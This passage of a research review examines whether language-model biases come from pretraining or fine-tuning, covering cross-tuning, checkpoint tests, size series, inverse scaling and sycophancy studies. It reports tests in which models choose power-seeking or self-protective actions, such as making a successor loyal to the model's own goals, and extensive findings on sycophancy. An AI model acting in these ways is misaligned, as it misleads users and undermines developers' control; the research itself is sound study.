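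They then looked for the same pattern in six models, three based on Llama 2 and three on Mistral, that other groups had fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset.

### How strong the evidence is

Itzhak and colleagues' results support a weaker version of their conclusion that pretraining is the main cause of these biases. Grouping the models by base gave a low silhouette score of 0.104, which means that models with the same base were only about a tenth closer to each other than to the rest. The average distance between models was 1.18 when they shared a base and 1.24 when they shared a dataset.

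Chance explains much of this closeness. The published standard deviations imply that two runs differing only in their seed would be about 1.1 apart, so most of the distance between any two models is noise. After averaging the three seeds, which removes some of this noise, changing the dataset moves OLMo's scores by 0.93 and T5's by 0.74, while changing the base model moves the scores by 0.98 with Tulu-2 and 0.91 with Flan. The base model still matters more than the dataset, but only slightly.

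Base models also differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo reads from left to right and learned by predicting the next token. T5 is larger, has a separate component that reads the whole question in both directions, and learned by filling in missing pieces of text. Any of these differences might affect how a model responds to framing. The replication partly addresses this objection, because the Llama 2 and Mistral models are much more alike in design and size. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect match could occur by chance one time in ten.

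A third difficulty is that the fine-tuning may have been too light to show the datasets' full effect. Itzhak and colleagues checked that their models made at least 85% of the gains in MMLU accuracy that the original fine-tuning had produced, but the biases were reproduced less fully. On valid arguments, the original Flan-T5 had a belief-bias score of 0.50, while the new T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10. For in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group), the scores were 0.90 and 0.19. If light fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's behaviour in place, the base model will seem to matter more. The replication helps with this difficulty too, because its six models had full fine-tuning.

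The amount of fine-tuning did matter in a closely related experiment. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. They had each one score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and independence higher, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way.

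The gap narrowed with more preference data, but overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In a further test with Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with the other two models. How much of a base model's character survives therefore depends on how much fine-tuning follows and on which models the researcher compares. Christian and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so their experiment tests only what survives preference training, not post-training as a whole.

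Fine-tuning the same base model in different ways can also produce different behaviour. Meta's chat model and Tülu 3 both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a misleading cue raised the probability of the answer it suggested, and the rise was about 0.15 smaller in Meta's model than in Tülu 3.

### Why this does not contradict the earlier result

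*Instructed to Bias* compared models before and after fine-tuning and traced biases to fine-tuning. The later *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used cross-tuning to explain why fine-tuned models differ from one another, and traced biases to pretraining. Their conclusions seem to disagree because the two papers made different comparisons.

A simple way to write a cross-tuned model's score is

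score = common level + effect of base model + effect of dataset + effect of the particular combination + chance

Cross-tuning can't detect an effect that all fine-tuning has in common, however large it is. If any instruction tuning added 0.20 to the certainty effect, all 12 models would shift by the same amount, so the distances between them and every silhouette score would stay the same. Detecting such a shared effect requires the untuned base models, which were not part of the clustering.

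Belief bias on valid arguments shows how both results can hold. The two base models' scores were almost equal, at 0.04 and −0.03. After fine-tuning on either dataset, OLMo's scores averaged about −0.2 and T5's about 0.1. The bias appeared only after fine-tuning, and the base model determined its direction. This pattern would be expected if fine-tuning exposes a latent bias, but also if the base models were not attempting the task and then, because their designs differ, learned to attempt it in different ways.

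The newer results show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's biases more like a person's. In *Instructed to Bias*, fine-tuning never lowered the certainty or belief scores, but in the released OLMo model it lowered the belief score on valid arguments well below zero.

### Testing after every stage of post-training

Cross-tuning treats fine-tuning as a single step, whereas testing the checkpoint from each stage can show when a bias appears. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random butterfly or number. It counted a model as biased on a request if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time.

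It then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation. It called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its favourite answer, and shallow if it didn't. The base model had a deep bias on 9.8% of the requests and a shallow one on 8.0%. After instruction tuning the figures were 10.8% and 25.0%, and at the end of post-training they were 12.6% and 38.9%. Nearly all the increase was in shallow biases, which depended on the wording of the request.

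The answers suggest that post-training preserved some biases and created others. The model chose the monarch butterfly 93% of the time before instruction tuning and 100% of the time afterwards. Asked for a random number, the base model always answered 1, while the instruction-tuned model gave 42 in 73% of its answers. The instruction data contains a request for a random number with the reply 42, but most biases had no single training example that could explain them. The instruction-tuned model's deepest biases matched the base model's most common answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest.

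Part of the first jump could come from the change of format, because the base model received the requests in a plain question-and-answer layout. The later increases are easier to attribute to the training, because they occurred between models that had all received assistant training.

A training stage can also change a model without changing its answers. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* gave models a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task. The message stopped just before the result, and the test measured how much more probability the model gave to the side that led to the harmless task. This preference rose only with DPO in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1.

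The test also measured what the model would have predicted at each of its layers. In the base model, the preference reached 0.31 in the later layers, and the last few reduced it to 0.10. Instruction tuning removed most of that internal preference. DPO built a stronger one, and 0.40 of it reached the output. So although the base model had a similar preference, DPO did not simply uncover it.

A stable internal pattern doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the neurons associated with social bias in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Their distribution over the layers hardly changed across eight post-training checkpoints, and the paper infers that pretraining had largely set it. But the location of these neurons doesn't determine how strongly they affect an answer.

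Stage-by-stage tests are limited because each stage changes both the method and the data, and starts from the previous stage's model. A jump in a behaviour after DPO therefore doesn't show that DPO would have the same effect on a base model. Developers also usually release only one run of each stage, so a small change between stages could be the kind of variation that Itzhak and colleagues found between seeds.

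### Changing the pretraining text and keeping the rest the same

The most direct way to test whether pretraining text causes a behaviour is to change the text. Biderman and colleagues altered the pronouns in Pythia's data for the last part of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the text throughout pretraining and then gave every model the same post-training.

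One study tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make a model behave more like the AI in them. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first version was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

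Each test question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one that would give an AI more power or protect it. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training so that the base models would know the format. This makes it less likely that a base model's score came from not attempting the questions.

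| Pretraining text | Harmful choices by the base model | On questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The middle column covers questions about scenarios discussed in the synthetic documents. The good examples also helped on the other questions, while the bad examples made no difference there.

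All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO. With a system prompt (a standing instruction) asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the one whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. Because the models had the same design and post-training, this gap, unlike the one between OLMo and T5, can be attributed to the pretraining data.

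However, post-training changed the order of the models. The one trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst beforehand, but afterwards it made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't assume that if one base model has more of a bias than another, its chat version will too.

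The timing of the data made a fairly small difference. When documents about well-behaved AI were added only in the last 1% or so of base-model training, 15.2% of the model's choices after post-training were harmful, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A habit that a researcher traces to "pretraining" may therefore come from a small amount of text near the end of it.

The main weakness is that Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Their error bars show variation between eight phrasings of the prompt, not between training runs. The 25-point gap is probably too large to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could more easily be. Researchers could use the same design to test the certainty effect by removing advice about gambles and investments from the pretraining text and checking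 whether the chat model still takes the $3,000.

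## Reading a series of model sizes

Retraining a model on altered text takes a lot of compute, but many developers have already released the same model in several sizes. Comparing these sizes takes much less, and can show whether a behaviour grows, shrinks or reverses as models become more capable. The results are easy to misread, though, because small models often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

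### Drawing the plot

The researcher starts with one family of models of different sizes that the developer trained as similarly as possible, and plots the behaviour against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Sizes usually grow by multiplication, and a log scale gives equal space to equal ratios. On an ordinary scale, the three Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters would almost overlap, far from the one with 12 billion.

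A second curve should show how well each model does the neutral task. For the certainty effect, this could be accuracy on the easy choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $2,000. If the bias score rises while accuracy stays flat, larger models probably have more of the bias. If both rise together, the larger models may just understand the question better.

The measure matters too. Counting a model's choices applies a pass mark, since an option counts only when it becomes the most probable one. In this invented example, four models answer one pair of questions, and the figures are the share of probability that each gives to the $3,000 rather than the gamble:

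| Model | Neutral version | Biasing version | Change in probability | Choice changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | No |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 | No |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | No |
| Largest | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Yes |

A bias can grow steadily with model size but look sudden in a count of the model's choices, which may show no effect until the largest model. Using many varied questions smooths out such jumps, but if the questions come from a few templates, the model's choices may all change at about the same size. Some jumps remain even with a continuous measure. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found sudden improvements with scale on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, under both continuous and pass/fail measures.

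The number of sizes in the series also matters. If size had no effect and the scores fell in random order, the chance that n scores would rise or fall all the way along the series would be 2/n!, which is one in three for three sizes, one in 12 for four and one in 60 for five. Each size is usually a single training run, and bias scores can vary a good deal with the random seed, so one model that departs from the trend is weak evidence of a real turning point.

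### Tasks on which larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. It drew 99 entries over two rounds, each with a plot of results from GPT-3 models. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to make sure the questions didn't just exploit quirks of one model family. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one.

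The organisers had people check a sample of the answers, because an answer key with "true" and "false" swapped would almost certainly produce inverse scaling. People agreed with the key at least 98% of the time on every winning task. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example of a winning task | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed | Writing "fonder" |
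| The model imitates flaws in its training text | Given "if P then Q" and "not Q", judge the conclusion "not P" | Rejecting a valid conclusion |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a multiple-choice question to which someone has added "not" | Answering as if "not" were absent |
| Correct examples suggest the wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was worth taking, whatever its outcome | Judging the bet by its outcome |

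The last task, Hindsight Neglect, resembles the choices between gambles that psychologists use. In the examples, every bet with good odds wins and every bet with bad odds loses. The final question breaks that pattern, perhaps with a good bet that lost. A model that has learned the rule "winning bets were good bets" will answer incorrectly, and a larger model may be better at learning such a rule.

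McKenzie and colleagues plotted performance against the amount of computation used in training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. On most winning tasks, performance declined in the majority of the model series they tested. But on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters, performance on several winning tasks fell at first and then recovered, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On Prompt Injection, in which the model has to obey an instruction to ignore later instructions, larger models did better up to a point and then worse.

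Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether performance also declines as one model trains for longer. They tested all eight Pythia sizes at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. The 12 tasks were ten of the prize winners and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers facts to popular misconceptions. For each task they fitted

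accuracy = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with every variable put on a common scale. All three effects were negative and significant for five tasks: both versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, the altered quotations, and a task that requires breaking a repeated pattern. Accuracy on these tasks fell with size and with training, and it fell faster during training in larger models. The abstract describes the five tasks as improving with scale overall, but the regression results show the opposite.

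On other tasks, the trend depended on which sizes were tested. Resisting Correction, which asks a model to copy a sentence exactly, including its mistakes, won a prize as a task on which larger models do worse. Across the Pythia models, accuracy rose with both size and training, except that the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training. In a series of Anthropic models, only the largest, with 52 billion parameters, began to decline. A researcher who tested only models of up to seven billion parameters would have reported steady improvement.

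The 64 results for each task come from only eight training runs. Successive checkpoints of one model share most of their training, so the regression's p-values probably make the trends look more certain than they are. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks already known to show inverse scaling, so their results can't show how common it is.

### Reading times and better predictions

A larger model can become less like a person without getting worse at its own task. People read unexpected words more slowly, and psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

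surprisal = −log P(word | earlier words)

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisal values should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested this with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two sets of reading times, one from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and one from eye-tracking of ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the reading times from simple facts such as each word's length and position, then added a model's surprisal values and measured how much the predictions improved.

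In all three families and on both sets of data, the smallest model fit reading times best, and the fit got worse with each larger model. The link between better text prediction and worse fit was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. Larger models gave too high a probability to nouns (including names) and adjectives, so they underestimated how long people would spend on them. Oh and Schuler think this happens because larger models memorise more of their enormous training text, which gives them knowledge that no reader has.

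The trend is unusually well supported because it rests on a continuous measure and three model families, each with four to eight sizes. But size may not be the main cause. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models of ordinary size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens and worse after that, so the massive amount of training data seemed to be mainly responsible for the poor fit of large models. The OPT models were trained on about 180 billion tokens, 90 times as many. If every model in a size series has seen too much text for a good fit, the series can't reveal this effect of training data, however many sizes it includes.

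### Sycophancy in small models

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, report a kind of sycophancy that seems to shrink with model size. They gave six vision-language models about 174,000 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters, each with a written description, and had the models score how well each portrait matched its description, from 0 to 100, and give reasons. Shah and colleagues called an evaluation sycophantic if the score was at least 70 but the reasons mentioned less than 30% of the described features, weighted by how distinctive they were. They excluded reasons that mostly copied the description.

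| Model | Parameters | Average score | Features mentioned | Sycophantic evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 0.45 billion | 88.8 | 46% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 86.0 | 45% | 11.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | 61.9 | 40% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 82.8 | 54% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | 73.7 | 55% | 6.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 8 billion | 56.0 | 35% | 8.5% |

Across the six models, the correlation between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of size was −0.96 (p = 0.002). Without the smallest model, LFM2-VL, it is about −0.71, which is not significant with five points. The six models also come from six developers, so they are not a size series, and the sycophancy rates of the two with seven billion parameters differ almost as much as those of any two of the larger five. Shah and colleagues' continuous measure, which subtracts the evidence a model cites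 from the score it gives, had a weaker correlation of −0.74 (p = 0.09).

The table also suggests that generous scoring could explain the result. The smallest model gave much higher scores than the largest, even though it mentioned more of the described features. An evaluation can count as sycophantic only if its score reaches 70, so a model that scores generously has more evaluations that could count. The prompts also didn't include a user's opinion for the models to agree with. The results are therefore better evidence that these small models praise too readily than that they try to please a user.

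*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) studied five Qwen chat models from three generations, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. It found that resistance to sycophancy generally rose with size, while the internal structure behind it varied with the training recipe.

### Intuitive errors that grew and then vanished

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) describe a reversal along OpenAI's GPT line. They gave ten models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people questions with a tempting wrong answer. There were 150 new versions of problems from the cognitive reflection test, 50 of each of three types:

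- **A price difference.** A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50.
- **A repeated number.** Two cleaners take two hours to clean two rooms. Five cleaners would clean five rooms in two hours as well, though five is tempting.
- **Doubling.** A patch of moss doubles every day and covers a rock in 264 days. It covered half the rock after 263 days, not 132.

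They sorted the answers into correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) and atypical (anything else). These are the percentages for selected models and for people, with the atypical share worked out from the other two where necessary:

| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15 | Under 5 | Over 80 |
| GPT-3 curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
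| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

Nearly all the correct answers from babbage and curie were to the repeated-number problems, which a model can get right by copying the most frequent number in the prompt. The later drop and recovery in correct answers therefore does not show that models lost a reasoning ability and regained it, because babbage and curie did not have one. Between curie and text-davinci-003, models became good enough at understanding the question to make the mistake that humans make.

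We can't tell from OpenAI's line alone whether size caused that growth, because text-davinci-003 also had different pretraining and post-training from the smaller GPT-3 models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) provides better evidence. It tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on the same problems. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer to the correct one. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they preferred atypical answers to both. None of these models had any fine-tuning, so the intuitive error can grow without it.

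The earlier preprint by Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. BLOOM gave intuitive answers to 56% of all the questions and LLaMA to 63%, while GPT-1, GPT-2 and a small GPT-Neo model mostly gave atypical answers.

It is harder to explain why the error disappeared in ChatGPT, because size, training data and fine-tuning may all have changed and OpenAI had published few details. Hagendorff and colleagues tested one possible cause, that ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning. When they told the models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive answers rose from zero to 10%. Writing out the reasoning therefore helped but was not the main cause of the improvement.

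Prompting reduced the error in text-davinci-003 without changing its weights. Asking it to use algebra raised its correct answers from 5% to 28% and cut its intuitive answers from 80% to 29%, but atypical answers rose to 43%. Solved examples worked better. Seven of them raised accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%, although a model could learn from them just to subtract one from the total.

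That shortcut doesn't work for the other set of questions, which contain a false assumption. One asks for the architect of a famous church but puts the church in the wrong city, and it is easy to name the architect without correcting the mistake. Text-davinci-003 corrected the false assumption in 18% of these questions without examples and in at least 64% with ten or more. The model could already give better answers with the same weights, so the improvement in ChatGPT did not have to come from a larger model.

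These tests make fine-tuning a plausible cause but can't confirm it. Confirming it would require asking the same 200 questions of both the base and chat models at several sizes within one family. If the error disappeared only in the chat models, and at every size, post-training would be the likely cause. If it also disappeared in the largest base model, pretraining at that scale would be enough to remove it.

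Results from closed models can also change between versions of a study. In the preprint, ChatGPT answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, but ChatGPT-3.5's score is about 63% when calculated from the figures in the published paper.

### Tests that are harder for small models

Developmental psychologists have long known that children can fail a test of an ability they have, for example because they don't understand the question or forget part of it. Hu and Frank call these extra difficulties task demands, and they asked whether task demands affect small language models more than large ones.

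Researchers measured each ability in an easier and a harder way. For reasoning problems, the easier way was to compare the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, and the harder way was to have it write an answer. For grammar, the easier way was to check whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one, and the harder way was to ask it which sentence was more grammatical.

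For tasks scored as right or wrong, they compared the two methods with the difference in log odds:

demand gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ is accuracy with the easier method and p₂ with the harder one. Suppose a small model scores 60% and 20%, and a large one scores 90% and 80%. Their gaps are about 1.79 and 0.81 in natural logarithms. The harder method makes the large model look four times as accurate as the small one, while with the easier method it is only one and a half times as accurate.

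In Hu and Frank's results, the gap between easier and harder test methods shrank significantly with model size for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage. It also tended to shrink for cognitive reflection test problems, but not significantly. The Pythia models were an exception. Their gap stayed fairly flat on several tasks, which may be because they had far less training data than the other models. The gap also depended on training time. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, an ability appeared earlier in training when tested with the easier methods than with the harder ones.

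An ability or bias that seems to appear at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that could not cope with the test format. If only the larger models can follow a long question about two gambles, the certainty effect will seem to emerge with size, even if a small model has the same attitude to risk. Repeating the test with an easier method shows whether the effect also appears in smaller models. If it does, the original plot partly reflected the demands of the task.

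### Newer models that have practised the test

Size series with many points often combine models from different years, which is risky because their training methods may differ. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares base models trained before November 2023 with those trained later, using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. From about that date, developers' reports began to mention methods such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. These methods give the model practice at the kind of question on the test, without putting the test questions themselves into the training data.

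To compare old and new models at equal training compute, they fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is training compute, c is the compute at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage in accuracy. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

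Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some rose from chance to well above it.

Two more tests support their explanation. When the researchers gave practice to only some of the older models, this produced a gap among them like the one between new and old models. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, but had a large one when the same questions were multiple choice. Memorising the questions would not explain why the advantage depended on the format.

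Practice can also change the shape of a size trend. As the models received more practice, sudden jumps in ability gradually disappeared, and progress became visible at much smaller sizes. This happened even on MMLU, where using a continuous measure had not removed the jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports a similar shift on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. After fine-tuning on all the available data, even the weakest models in the study were past the point where performance starts to rise sharply.

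Giving models equal practice works well for measuring an ability, but it is less safe for measuring a bias. Fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary assistant examples was enough to make Llama 3.1 follow misleading cues in the chat template, so practice could create or expose the effect being measured. It is safer to use neutral practice questions in the same format and to report bias scores from before and after practice. For a base model, the later scores describe a lightly fine-tuned model, not the original.

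### Bias scores that move with the neutral condition

A larger model can also have a lower bias score because it behaves differently in the neutral version of the test. This may have happened when Itzhak and colleagues compared Flan-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) with Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion). XXL had higher bias scores for the certainty effect, the cheap decoy target and belief bias on valid arguments, but lower scores for the expensive decoy target and belief bias on invalid arguments.

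The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the last of these. One figure caption says that the larger model was more accurate on neutral arguments, the ones with invented words. The main text says that it was less accurate on them, and that this lowered its score. The definition shows which explanation can work:

score = rejection rate for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions − rejection rate for invalid neutral arguments

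Rejecting an invalid argument is the correct answer, so the second rate is the model's accuracy on invalid neutral arguments. Suppose both models reject 90% of the unbelievable arguments:

| Invented case | Neutral accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40% | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Larger model, more accurate on neutral arguments | 60% | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Larger model, less accurate on neutral arguments | 20% | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |

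Lower neutral accuracy raises the score, so the caption's explanation fits the definition and the text's does not. We can't tell from the definition which model was more accurate. But if the larger model did worse on neutral arguments, its rejection rate for unbelievable ones must have fallen even further to produce a lower score.

Neither explanation would mean that the larger model was less swayed by belief. Itzhak and colleagues also report that it accepted more of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. This is the classic form of the bias, and the score leaves it out. The fall in the expensive-decoy score is not good evidence of less bias either, because the larger model already chose the expensive product in nearly every neutral question. Plotting the biasing and neutral rates as separate lines would show both problems, which a single line for the score hides. Two sizes are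 also too few to establish a trend, even if the difference between them is measured correctly.

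## Repeating a comparison across model families: the case of sycophancy

A result from one model family may reflect only one developer's training methods, so researchers repeat the comparison in other families. Sycophancy, which means giving the answer the user seems to favour because the user favours it, is a good example. Researchers have compared it in base and chat models since 2022 and have disagreed about whether it comes from pretraining or post-training.

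### Two developers' models, two results

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each question, a user gave a short biography that revealed their views, then asked about politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's view. Models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as models with a lot of it, which suggested that the sycophancy came from pretraining. Perez and colleagues noted that web text contains conversations between people with similar views.

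The forum writer nostalgebraist found this hard to believe. Nothing in the prompt shows that this particular assistant agrees with people, so a model that predicts text well shouldn't be almost certain that it will. Nostalgebraist gave the language-processing questions to OpenAI's models and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the user's view. A first run used 200 to 400 questions per model, and 50% would mean no preference:

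| Model | Type | Probability of the matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% |
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuned | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned with RLHF | 93% |

A more careful run in 2023 gave similar results and added OpenAI's newer base models, which also stayed near 50%. An OpenAI researcher then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

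Code-davinci-002 is the base model of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so its score of 57% should be compared with their scores, which are both above 90%. The rise did not require RLHF, because text-davinci-002 never had it. But OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-001 with the same method as text-davinci-002, and it scored only 60%. The method alone can't explain the rise, so the data or the base model must also matter.

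### Three explanations that did not work

Perez and colleagues counted how often the answer matching the user's view was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged that answer's probability. These methods can give very different scores. A model that gives the matching answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% by averaging but 100% by counting. When nostalgebraist rescored the OpenAI models by counting, the results hardly changed.

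Anthropic's prompts ended with the assistant starting to say which answer it believed was best, but nostalgebraist's left those words out. Adding them changed the results slightly, raising davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowering davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%.

Readers wondered whether Anthropic's model with no RLHF was really a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had first trained its models to behave as if they had just read 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. This training could easily teach a model to agree with users, but Perez had already told nostalgebraist that the 2022 paper did not use it.

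The remaining possibility was that the two companies' pretraining differed in some way that affected sycophancy. Outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's base models, so the discussion ended there.

### Evidence for preference training and for instruction tuning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known case that human preferences are partly responsible for sycophancy. They tested five assistants, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

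This shows that the preference data rewarded sycophancy, but not that preference training created it. Sharma and colleagues also tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that some kinds of sycophancy increased, but that sycophancy was already present at the start. They inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. Both stages come before reinforcement learning, so the measurement can't separate their effects.

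Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison with Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They put Perez and colleagues' questions to four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning made the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. Among the base models, sycophancy also rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. If so, some of the rise with size comes from better understanding of the question, as on other tests that are harder for small models.

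By the end of 2023, large base models from Anthropic and Google had shown sycophancy, and OpenAI's had shown almost none.

### Seven misleading cues in five families

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* repeated one test on five matched pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used seven cues, each of which points to a wrong answer:

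- The user suggests the answer, for example with "I think the answer is C".
- The prompt includes an irrelevant argument for it.
- The prompt includes a true but irrelevant fact that points to it.
- The worked examples have wrong answers.
- The worked examples link a surface feature, a question ending in the word "squares", to the wrong letter.
- The worked examples teach the model to judge bets by their outcomes, as in the Hindsight Neglect task.
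- A fake earlier turn shows the assistant already giving the wrong answer.

Only the user's suggestion is sycophancy in the usual sense. Every question also had a neutral version without the cue. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue and chose the suggested wrong answer with it, and "resisted" if it was right both times.

In four families, the base model flipped on 0.2% to 3.9% as many questions as the chat model, but in Qwen2.5 it flipped on 1.52 times as many. The paper concludes that post-training largely shapes this susceptibility and treats Qwen2.5 as an outlier.

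### How many questions could have flipped

A question counts only if the model first answered it correctly, and the base models did so on far fewer questions. The published totals allow a comparison of rates:

| Family | Base: flipped | Base: resisted | Base rate | Chat: flipped | Chat: resisted | Chat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 | 6,733 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 | 11,236 | 32% |
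| Mistral | 95 | 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 | 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 | 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5,580 | 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 | 11,906 | 24% |

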